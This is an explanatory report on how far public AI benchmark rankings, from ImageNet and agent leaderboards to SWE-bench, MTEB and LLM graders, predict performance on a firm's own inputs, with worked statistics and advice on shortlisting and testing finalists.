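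A firm still can't tell whether a public ranking will hold for its own task just from how closely its inputs resemble the benchmark's. Better ImageNet models helped most on protein slides, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, and barely helped on leaf disease, where the photographs look fairly ordinary.

How the models were prepared also affects where each result applies. Recht and colleagues tested finished models unchanged, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned them for each task, and Salaudeen and Hardt trained new ones from scratch. The ImageNot result therefore applies to model designs rather than finished models. It should reassure a company that trains its own classifier, but it is less relevant to a firm that buys a finished document reader, because that product also depends on the vendor's training data. Recht and colleagues' result is closer to the buyer's situation, but it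 covers only inputs collected to resemble the benchmark's.

The accounting firm would be buying a finished model and using it on very different inputs, a case neither study covers. PureDocBench does cover it, and the ranking of document readers there changed a good deal between clean pages and real captures.

### Language models and agents

According to *Position* (2025), a paper that criticises the use of human exams to test AI, rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data. Most of the image classifiers had learned from ImageNet, but each maker of language models assembles its own training data, and outsiders seldom know what is in it. Hardt agrees that such differences in training data threaten rankings, and he proposes giving the models equal practice, a remedy he tested with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner.

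Wang and Heckel compared how models ranked on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematical problems. The two rankings differed considerably when the models were tested unmodified, but agreed much more after each model had practised with their method. The rankings on GSM8K and a closely related variant, GSM-Plus, agreed both before and after practice. A buyer who will use a model unmodified therefore cannot assume that two benchmarks will rank models in the same order, even if both test mathematics.

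Language models are more consistent on a larger scale. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number, called a common factor, which explained 81% of the variation in scores. One reason to expect a common factor is that newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. The 81% corresponds to a high correlation of 0.9, but the models in the study differ widely in capability. Among finalists with a fifth of that spread, range restriction would reduce the correlation to about 0.4. The common factor comes entirely from benchmarks, so a firm whose work resembles none of them has to assume that it applies there too.

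Adding models to a leaderboard that combines many tasks can also reverse the order of models already on it. Hardt compares such leaderboards to elections in which each task is a voter that ranks the models, and voting theorists have shown that every method of combining such rankings has flaws. Suppose a leaderboard counts how often each model beats the others. P beats Q at coding and mathematics, and Q beats P at translation, so P leads by two wins to one. Two weak models then join. Both lose to P and Q at coding and mathematics, but at translation they beat P and lose to Q. P now has three wins at coding, three at mathematics and none at translation, for a total of six. Q has two, two and three, for a total of seven, so it takes the lead although neither P nor Q has changed.

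Averaging the accuracies instead would avoid this, but tasks with widely spread scores would then dominate the ranking. Hardt concludes that rankings become more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more diverse, and that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to these combined benchmarks.

In AI agents, the harness adds another source of disagreement. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The attempts came from 54 models in 13 harnesses, with each reasoning setting counted as a separate model. The researchers estimated the reliability of each ranking, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. For a single benchmark it is

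reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

where t is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. T measures how far a model's advantage depends on the task, H how far it depends on the harness, and R is what remains. More tasks reduce the terms with T and R, but they leave H/h as it was.

Reliability on the nine benchmarks was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two random combinations is actually better about 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with about 63% to 87% for two random models. The lowest model reliability was 0.148, on a set of web-browsing tasks called Online-Mind2Web. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it to only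 0.153.

These estimates are rough, because each benchmark was run with only two or three harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web, the measured agreement between harnesses was 0.15, but the plausible range runs from almost zero to 0.58. Reliability also refers only to new tasks like those in the benchmark, so a combination of model and harness could have a reliability of 0.99 on a benchmark and still do badly on a firm's own requests.

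Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues also estimated each model's lasting advantage across the nine and checked these estimates against four other agent benchmarks. On average, the estimates ordered about 89% of model pairs correctly, compared with 73% for a plain average of scores. Three of the checks involved only six or seven models. The fourth involved 20, but it used SWE-bench Verified, and one of the original nine benchmarks is a small subset of it. The result is still encouraging for broad rankings, but the order of many neighbouring models remained close to chance.

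This is compatible with Hardt's warning about diverse tasks, because the two concern different kinds of stability. More varied tasks give irrelevant entrants more chances to change the order of a ranking based on wins, but they also make an estimate of general ability steadier, because a model's special strength on one benchmark counts for less. If the accounting firm only needs a model to read scans, it needs neither kind of stability, because it is looking for that special strength.

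### Three uses of a public score

Benchmark rankings are best supported as a way to make a shortlist. When candidates differ widely and the benchmark at least loosely resembles the work, the lowest-ranked ones are unlikely to be the best choice. A firm with unusual inputs should keep more candidates. A shortlist of the top three on PureDocBench's clean pages would have excluded the document reader that did best on real captures, while a shortlist of six would have kept it. For agents, several varied benchmarks filter candidates better than a long run on one. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of their nine benchmarks would rank models with a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set.

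A public ranking is weak evidence for choosing between finalists. This may not matter if the real inputs are close to the benchmark's, since two near-tied models will probably do about equally well. On different inputs, the choice can matter a great deal, as with the two document readers that tied on scanned pages but not on angled photographs. The firm should test its finalists on its own inputs, and it should test agents in the harness it intends to deploy. Those agent results are specific to one combination of model and harness, but that is the one the firm will use.

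This evidence doesn't support using a leaderboard error rate as an estimate of the error rate on other data. The best CIFAR-10 model misclassified 1.6% of the old images and 4.5% of the new ones, nearly three times the rate, even though researchers had chosen the new images to be as similar as possible to the old ones. Applying a fixed correction to the score doesn't work either, because the drop differs between benchmarks. By the two formulas above, 80% accuracy on the old images corresponds to 68.6% on the new images for ImageNet and 62.5% for CIFAR-10.

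Even on identical questions, a model's score depends on the test setup. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by Epoch AI in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. The open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some of the companies that host it and below 40% through others. The accounting firm can get a reliable error rate only by running the chosen pipeline, as it will be deployed, on a labelled sample of its own pages.

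## Coding agents: benchmark issues and developers' own requests

A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it read a project's files, run commands and edit the code. SWE-bench and its successors are the usual benchmarks for these agents. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard up to September 2025, 74 of them from companies. Researchers have collected the requests that developers type to coding agents at work, which can be used to measure how much benchmark tasks differ from real requests and how that difference affects scores.

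### How a SWE-bench task works

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 widely used Python projects. Each task started as an issue, a public report on the code-hosting site GitHub in which someone describes a bug or asks for a feature. A developer then dealt with it in a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge into the main code if they approve.

The benchmark uses the project's code as it was just before that change. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets this code and the text of the issue, then writes a patch, or set of edits. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which the agent doesn't see. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the original change and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks anything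 else.

For SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and removed those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests, leaving 500. SWE-bench Pro has 731 harder tasks from larger projects in several programming languages. It supplements each issue with a list of requirements that the tests check.

### What developers ask for

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 1,229 issues from SWE-bench Verified and Pro with 718 requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of almost 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They kept the first request from each session in which the developer wanted new code or help with a bug, and removed text that software had generated. They then used GPT-5.4 to sort the contents of each issue and request into a few kinds of information.

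A developer might type, "The export crashes when the list is empty, fix it." That is a problem statement and nothing else. It doesn't say whether the program should write an empty file or show a warning, which Kim and colleagues call the desired behaviour. Requests with only a problem statement, or a problem statement plus odds and ends such as links and dates, made up 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark problems. The more useful details were rare in real requests:

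| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software versions and other details of the environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| New features: the reason for wanting the feature | 8.9% | 96.1% |

About 87% of the real requests were casual in style, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal. Real requests were also shorter, averaging 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks. The gap may be this small because some developers paste in long error messages.

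People typed these 718 requests, but agents also receive text written by software. Kim and colleagues discarded 871 of 1,589 requests, mostly because software had written them. The discarded requests included 523 plans drafted by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such plans are still inputs to agents, and they probably contain more detail than typed requests. If so, sparse requests make up less than 88% of agents' real inputs.

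### The same tasks with less information

To measure the effect on scores, Kim and colleagues took 381 tasks from the two benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the descriptions in a casual, direct style. In 278 of them, they kept only the problem statement, and in the other 103 they also kept the miscellaneous details. The code and the tests stayed the same, so a change in score comes from the request. Seven models attempted both versions three times each in the same simple harness. The table gives the percentage of tasks they resolved, with the standard deviation across the three runs:

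| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 ± 0.6 | 45.9 ± 2.0 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 ± 0.5 | 43.5 ± 0.8 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 ± 1.7 | 41.6 ± 0.9 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 ± 1.2 | 44.0 ± 1.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 ± 1.4 | 40.7 ± 1.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 ± 1.1 | 36.7 ± 2.9 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 ± 0.5 | 30.1 ± 1.7 | −4.0 |

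Every model did worse on the realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average. Each drop was at least three times the standard error expected from variation between runs. The average drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features.

The ranking changed much less. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed first, and the bottom three kept their places. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its lead over Qwen is half a point, which is within the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo and Qwen, but for that test they counted a task as resolved if the model succeeded in at least two of its three runs. In the average scores, the shift is 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1. Seven models give 21 pairs to compare, so one significant result could easily be luck.

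MiMo V2.5 Pro's 2.4-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash is more reliable, at about three standard errors. But the two were practically tied on the original descriptions, so the realistic requests separated them without reversing a real lead. A buyer who picked Qwen for its second place would have paid about 16 cents per task, instead of 6.5 for MiMo V2.5 Pro, without getting measurably better results. The original scores didn't justify that choice either, since Qwen's one-point lead there was also within the noise.

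### Which details make a difference

Kim and colleagues then gave four of the models requests containing different combinations of information. When they rewrote the descriptions casually but kept all the information, bug-fix scores didn't change on average and scores on new features fell by 1.8 points. None of these changes was statistically significant.

For bug fixes, removing the miscellaneous details, the environment and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered them by a further 8.0 points on average (7.1 to 8.9 across models). This larger effect doesn't seem to depend on the order of removal. In ten comparisons with the two DeepSeek models, adding the desired behaviour raised the score by 6.4 to 10.4 points, whatever else the request contained. Steps to reproduce made little difference on average, but they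 may still be essential for particular bugs.

For new features, scores were 3.4 points lower on average without the reason for the request, though the evidence is weaker. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, while the other three models lost 1.8 to 2.8, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest the effect is smaller because a feature request already describes what the program should do.

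Length is a poor guide to how closely a benchmark matches real requests, because a benchmark maker could cut every issue to the length of a typical request and still leave in the description of the desired behaviour, which most developers omit. A simple improvement to the pipeline could be to have the agent ask for the desired behaviour before starting work when a bug report doesn't include it.

### How far the 6.4 points apply in use

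The 381 tasks exaggerate the difference between an average benchmark problem and an average request. Kim and colleagues needed descriptions with every kind of information so that they could remove each kind. The original descriptions are therefore unusually complete, and the rewritten ones are all sparse, even though 12% of real requests contain more information.

The shares in the first table allow a rough correction for bug fixes. If stating the desired behaviour is worth 8.0 points, and the share stating it falls from 73.5% to 5.4%, the expected loss is 0.681 × 8.0, or about 5.4 points. The other missing details might add a point. The loss from the real difference in information could therefore be about a third smaller than the 9.8 points the same four models lost on RealSWE's bug fixes. This assumes that the desired behaviour matters as much in issues that omit it. It may matter less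 there, since some people leave out what is obvious.

The tests may also count some reasonable patches as failures. For tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Kim and colleagues merged the list of requirements into the description before sorting and removing information. An agent that isn't told whether the export should write an empty file or show a warning has to guess, and only the original developer's choice passes the tests. Some users would be happy with either. Others would correct the agent in their next message, but the study uses only the first request.

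In other respects, real use could be harder than RealSWE. The tasks still come from well-known open-source projects, and a model that remembers the original fix may need less explanation than it would for a company's private code. GPT-5.4 may also write more orderly requests than a hurried developer. Human reviewers found that it nearly always preserved the meaning, but that doesn't show that the problems resemble those in daily work. The seven models did not include the strongest of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, which might be better or worse at guessing what a user wants.

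### New issues and unfamiliar projects

RealSWE changes the wording of existing tasks. An earlier study, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), used ordinary GitHub issues but took new ones from a wider range of projects. Its benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, contains 1,319 issues posted between January 2024 and April 2025 in 93 Python projects. Software selected the issues, set up each project and checked the tests, so the benchmark can grow without much human work.

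The OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 19.25% of the tasks on SWE-bench-Live. Leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified were above 60% at the time, but many of them used far more attempts or steps per task. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the same agent on SWE-bench Verified with their own settings, and it resolved 43.20%. So a large part of the apparent 40-point gap came from differences in how people ran the agents, and about 24 points remained.

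Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents had become overfitted to SWE-bench, and as evidence they divided the new tasks by project. The agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. The 4.1-point difference has a standard error of about 3.1, so it could be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the 20-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and the new tasks from familiar projects. Unfamiliar projects therefore can't explain most of the drop from SWE-bench Verified to the new tasks.

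Contamination is one possible explanation, because people had been copying and discussing the older tasks online since 2023. But the agent did about equally well on new issues from every quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so if seeing a public fix in training helped a lot, the agent would probably have done better on the earlier issues. This is only weak evidence against a large contamination effect, because solutions to a famous benchmark appear in many more places than an ordinary fix does.

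Difficulty probably explains a good deal of the difference in results. Developers had removed unclear tasks from SWE-bench Verified by hand, while SWE-bench-Live relies on automatic checks that can't detect whether an issue gives enough information. The SWE-bench-Live tasks also seem to need larger changes. The original fixes changed about 17 lines on average in a sample of 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects, compared with 103 in SWE-bench-Live, where the median was only 24. The agent resolved 48% of tasks whose original fix changed fewer than five lines of one file, but less than 10% of those whose fix changed over 100 lines or at least three files.

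Even the familiar projects appear in a different mix. About 84% of the 216 tasks come from three of them, Matplotlib, Pylint and Sphinx, and none come from Django, which supplies many of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues did not compare old and new tasks with similar projects and sizes of change, so their results can't separate difficulty from contamination. The 24 points measure how badly the old score predicted the new one for this agent, but they aren't an estimate of contamination.

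In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited Pro in *Separating signal from noise* and found problems there too. The tests in a pull request check one developer's change, so they can reject a different patch that also solves the problem. Better tests and new tasks would fix these problems, but the input would still be a detailed public issue.

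### Passing the tests and getting merged

A patch that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use, because a project's maintainers may apply a stricter standard. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice had people review agents' patches to measure the difference.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers examined 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had faulty or missing documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of those four, about a third of the time the whole task had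 originally taken, though they call this estimate very rough.

The study was small, and the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects. Both projects have high standards for documentation and formatting, which someone writing a script for personal use may not care about.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by agents using five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as failures. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written a patch, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

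Maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable, so METR also had them review 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' merge rates by this figure, so an agent with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without the correction.

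Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem, despite passing every test. GPT-5's patches had more code quality problems than the Anthropic models' patches, so a team with strict conventions might rank the models differently from one that only needs the code to run.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after comments. More detailed instructions might also have prevented many rejections. The most recent model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer models could do better. METR found some signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but the result depended on which models it included.

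The losses that METR and RealSWE measured can't simply be added. METR's agents worked from the full GitHub issues, and RealSWE used automatic tests. A maintainer might also have rejected a patch that failed because the request was vague, so adding the two losses could count that patch twice.

### Cursor's private benchmark

A company that runs a coding agent can build a benchmark from the real requests it already has. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions, not its customers'. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains how Cursor found the tasks. A tool called Cursor Blame traces code that an engineer has saved to the project back to the request that produced it. This gives Cursor both a real request and a solution that someone chose to keep.

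The requests in CursorBench are short and often vague. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one is just a stack trace (the list of steps a program was carrying out when it crashed) followed by the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model detects the mistake. Cursor's evaluation team reportedly built the benchmark after public scores stopped matching developers' reactions to new models. Anthropic published this account as a customer story to promote its models, so it is not independent evidence that CursorBench predicts those reactions any better.

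CursorBench solves much of the problem that RealSWE found with public benchmarks, at least for Cursor's own engineers. They work on one company's software and know its agent unusually well, so their requests may differ from those of a customer maintaining an old payroll system. Because CursorBench starts from saved code, it could also leave out requests for which the agent produced nothing worth keeping. These may include the hardest ones, so unless Cursor adds them another way, the benchmark could be easier than its engineers' daily work.

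Outsiders can't check this because Cursor keeps the tasks private. Even the scores Epoch AI publishes come from Cursor's own leaderboard. Cursor also has a stake in the ranking because it develops its own coding model, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that model's CursorBench results alongside results on other benchmarks. Even if the scoring is fair, a company that tunes its model on the same kinds of request it uses for testing has an advantage over its competitors. That advantage may be a real benefit to Cursor's engineers, but it may not carry over to developers at other firms.

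## Retrieval, document and grading steps chosen by public scores

CursorBench tests a complete agent on complete requests. Firms that work with documents often have no such test. They build a pipeline from several suppliers' parts, and each kind of part has its own leaderboard.

Suppose the accounting firm wants a pipeline that answers questions about its contracts, such as how much notice it must give to cancel the office cleaning. A document reader turns the scanned contracts into text, and a splitter cuts the text into passages of a few hundred words. An embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the same model converts the question, and the search step returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model reads those passages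 and writes an answer. A grader, often another language model, scores a sample of the answers so that the firm can see whether changes to the pipeline help.

The firm could choose the top-ranked document reader on OmniDocBench, the top-ranked embedding model on the MTEB benchmark, a language model from a general leaderboard, and a grader from a software package with its default settings. It would then have a whole pipeline without having tested any part of it on a contract. This may be common. NVIDIA, which sells software for such pipelines, writes that many teams without good labelled data use public retrieval benchmarks as proxies, though this is a vendor's impression, not a survey finding.

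### What an embedding leaderboard averages

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, started in 2022. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the de facto reference leaderboard for embedding models. According to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), the current English version has 41 datasets of seven types: retrieval, reranking, classification, clustering, pair classification, semantic similarity and summarisation. The headline score is the average over all 41 datasets.

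Only retrieval and reranking (sorting passages that a first search has found) resemble what the accounting firm needs. If a quarter of the datasets tested retrieval, a model that was 4 points better than another at retrieval and 2 points worse at everything else would have a headline score half a point lower, so a firm that sorted the list by headline score would prefer the model that was worse at retrieval.

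*FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025), a financial counterpart to MTEB, provides a real example of this. Tang and Yang tested 15 methods on 35 English datasets of the same seven types. Their own model, Fin-E5, had the highest average at 67.67, just ahead of the commercial model voyage-3-large at 67.65. But voyage-3-large scored higher on retrieval, with 74.63 to Fin-E5's 71.05. Fin-E5 made up the difference mainly on classification and pair classification, which the firm's pipeline doesn't use.

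Even the retrieval score is an average over a particular mix of datasets. *Granite Embedding Models* (2025) explains that in the original MTEB, the score covers 15 datasets from an older collection called BEIR. The measure is nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant passages in the first ten results, with more credit for higher positions. BEIR was assembled from existing datasets, some of them created for other purposes. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) points out that in several of them, the relevant document is just the exact answer to a question. A question about a contract may take two clauses and a later amendment to answer. *Granite Embedding Models* also gives an average without MS MARCO, one of the 15 datasets, because many competing models train on it.

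### General and financial rankings

An earlier paper by Tang and Yang (2024), *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, compared how models rank on MTEB and on FinMTEB. For each type of task, it reports the rank correlation, which is negative if the order tends to reverse:

| Type of task | Rank correlation between MTEB and FinMTEB |
|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.60 |
| Retrieval | 0.30 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.30 |
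| Reranking | −0.10 |
| Pair classification | −0.30 |
| Clustering | −0.70 |
| Classification | −0.80 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but the test is far too weak to support Tang and Yang's conclusion that performance on MTEB is not correlated with performance on financial text. The paper describes seven models, but the p-values fit a sample of five. With five models, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant, so the table can't distinguish a ranking that transfers well from one that doesn't transfer at all.

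The overall scores of all seven models give a more favourable picture:

| Model | MTEB | FinMTEB |
|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 | 59.98 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 | 64.75 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 | 58.95 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 | 54.31 |

The rank correlation between the MTEB and financial scores is 0.75, just short of significance. The two weakest models rank last on both benchmarks, but the order above them changes. The MTEB leader scores 1.7 points below the best model for finance, and gte-Qwen2 leads text-embedding-3-small by 4.9 points on MTEB but trails it by 1.4 on the financial benchmark. The financial scores are also somewhat uncertain, since bge-large-en-v1.5 scores 58.95 in the 2024 paper and 63.01 in the 2025 one.

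The 2025 paper has better evidence on retrieval than the correlation of 0.30. Tang and Yang drew 50 examples at random, 500 times for each model on each benchmark, and split the variation in scores by source. They attribute about 84% of it to differences between models that held on both benchmarks, and 5% to the difference between the benchmarks. The remaining 11% includes chance and every change in the models' relative strengths between benchmarks. Models that searched general text much better therefore tended to search financial text better too. But one or two very weak models could account for a large part of the 84%, so it is weaker evidence about how the top models compare.

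When top models' scores are close, their ranking can easily change on a harder test of the same subject. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests models on existing datasets and on harder versions of them. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, four models scored 92.39, 92.30, 92.04 and 90.93 on the original data and 83.94, 87.55, 79.56 and 84.62, respectively, on the harder version. The spread grew from 1.5 points to 8, and the last model moved up to second. The same four models kept their order on BiorxivS2S, a clustering dataset where their original scores ranged from 33 to 56.

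A newer retrieval benchmark, RTEB, is meant to make scores harder to inflate. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) describes it as a mixture of open and private datasets covering fields such as law, finance, healthcare and code. Developers can run the open part themselves, but they must submit their model to be tested on the private part. In the blog post *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, stephantul notes that this requirement stops a developer with a lot of computing power from climbing the leaderboard alone, but creates a good deal of work for the maintainers.

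If a model does well on the open datasets and badly on the private ones, it may have been trained on the open ones. In July 2026, however, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard page carried a notice that the maintainers had temporarily removed the private column. Until it returns, a buyer can't make that comparison there. Keeping a dataset private also doesn't make it match the buyer's documents. A private collection of court rulings is still a mismatch for a buyer who needs to search cleaning contracts.

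### Library collections

The best evidence that rankings of embedding models are stable comes from library cataloguing. Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, searched all 1,451 task definitions in the MTEB software and found none about cataloguing. He then had language models write 62,899 documents, each with a specified subject, genre, audience and other properties, and tested embedding models on them.

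Artificial documents might rank models differently from real ones, so Bommarito repeated the subject tasks on two natural collections. One consisted of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. The other, LCSHBench, consisted of catalogue records from three American universities. For 24 models, including simple word-counting methods, the rank correlations were:

| Task | SHELF and Gutenberg | SHELF and LCSHBench |
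|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Retrieval | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Clustering | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The two natural collections agreed even more closely on classification, at 0.96. Bommarito set 0.6 as the minimum correlation that would count as agreement before running retrieval and clustering, so he is less likely to have chosen the threshold to flatter the results.

SHELF scores didn't carry over to Gutenberg. A simple classification method scored 0.88 out of 1 when trained and tested on SHELF, and 0.51 when trained and tested on Gutenberg. When Bommarito trained it on SHELF and tested it on Gutenberg, it scored 0.32. He says a SHELF score does not estimate accuracy on a library's own catalogue.

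SHELF and FinMTEB disagree less than their headline results suggest. SHELF changes only the documents and keeps the task the same, which is to sort texts into 21 subjects. FinMTEB's "classification" covers tasks such as detecting fraud or judging whether a central bank's statement is hawkish, which differ from MTEB's classification tasks in more than vocabulary. SHELF also tests many more models than FinMTEB, and they vary widely in quality, which affects how closely rankings agree. When SHELF had run only its first nine models, all of them small, the rankings on subject and genre had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.82 for all 24 models.

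The largest model in SHELF has 596 million parameters, while several top models on general leaderboards have billions. When Bommarito removed the three weakest models, his lowest correlation fell to 0.66, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.93. So SHELF supports using one library collection to shortlist models for another, but it doesn't test whether MTEB would have produced the same shortlist.

### Errors from the reading step

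MTEB's datasets contain digital text, so an embedding model's score doesn't measure how well it retrieves text from a bad scan. The search step can't find a clause that the document reader has garbled or dropped. The PureDocBench results showed that the best reader on clean pages can lose its lead on real captures. Its errors would then affect every later step.

A document reader's average score also gives all text equal weight. On a contract page of 2,000 characters, a reader that gets 20 characters wrong, all in the standard wording at the bottom, scores 99%. A reader whose only mistake is turning "90 days" into "30 days" scores 99.95%. The first reader is still better for the question about the cleaning contract, because its errors don't affect the answer.

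Speech recognition has the same problem, in pipelines that take questions by phone. Its usual measure is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a caller says "please don't renew the cleaning contract after the thirteenth of March" and the recogniser drops "please" and one "the", it gets 2 of the 11 words wrong, an error rate of 18%. If it writes "thirtieth" instead of "thirteenth", the rate is 9%, but the firm may pay for a contract it wanted to cancel. Accents, background noise and poor phone lines are strata, just as scans and photographs are for a document reader. The recogniser with the lowest error rate on recordings of people reading aloud in a quiet room may not have the lowest on the firm's calls. A firm that cares mostly about dates and amounts should count errors in them separately.

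### Graders that measure something else

Software packages offer ready-made graders for qualities such as "helpfulness" and "faithfulness". An answer is usually considered faithful if the retrieved passages support it. Suppose the search step finds last year's cleaning contract, which has a notice period of 30 days, and misses the new one, which has 90. The answer "30 days" is faithful to the retrieved passage but wrong. The same thing happens if the document reader misreads 90 as 30, because the grader receives only the reader's text.

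Helpfulness scores can fail differently. If the contract doesn't mention notice, the right answer is that it doesn't, but a grader may rate a confident guess as more helpful. Both scores might rise while the pipeline keeps making the mistakes that cost the firm money.

Another common method grades an answer by how close its embedding is to that of a reference answer. Tang and Yang measured how well this closeness matches people's judgement of similarity, using pairs of passages from company annual reports. None of the neural embedding models they tested reached a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings, while a method that only counts shared words reached 0.48. Passages from annual reports are not answers to questions, so these figures don't show how well such a grader would work on the firm's contracts, but they are a good reason to check one before trusting it.

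Bommarito rejected an embedding score for a related reason. He wanted to know whether telling the writing models to avoid using a topic's name as a label made their documents drift off the topic. Removing the name would lower the similarity score between the document and the name, even if the document still covered the topic. He instead used a judge that wasn't shown which instruction had produced each document. In its ratings, coverage dropped by 11.7 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3.4 to 19.5.

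### Checking a grader against an expert

The direct way to check a grader is to have an expert grade some of the same answers. How often the two agree is a poor measure of the grader, because most answers are usually right. In an invented example, the firm's contracts manager checks 200 answers and finds 180 correct and 20 wrong. A grader that passes everything agrees with her 90% of the time. A second grader catches 14 of the 20 wrong answers but also fails 18 correct ones. It agrees with her only 88% of the time, even though it is the only useful grader of the two because the first catches no wrong answers.

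Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept its pass rate but assigned grades at random. It is 90% for the first grader, whose kappa is therefore 0. The second grader passes 84% of the answers, so its chance agreement is (0.90 × 0.84) + (0.10 × 0.16), or 77.2%, and its kappa is 0.47.

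The first version of SHELF had a similar flaw. It tested whether models could tell matching pairs of documents from non-matching ones and scored them by F1, which here combines the share of a model's "match" labels that are correct with the share of true matches it finds. On three of the tasks, the median model labeled every pair a match. It was right half the time, no better than chance, but still scored 0.667. Bommarito then switched to a different measure.

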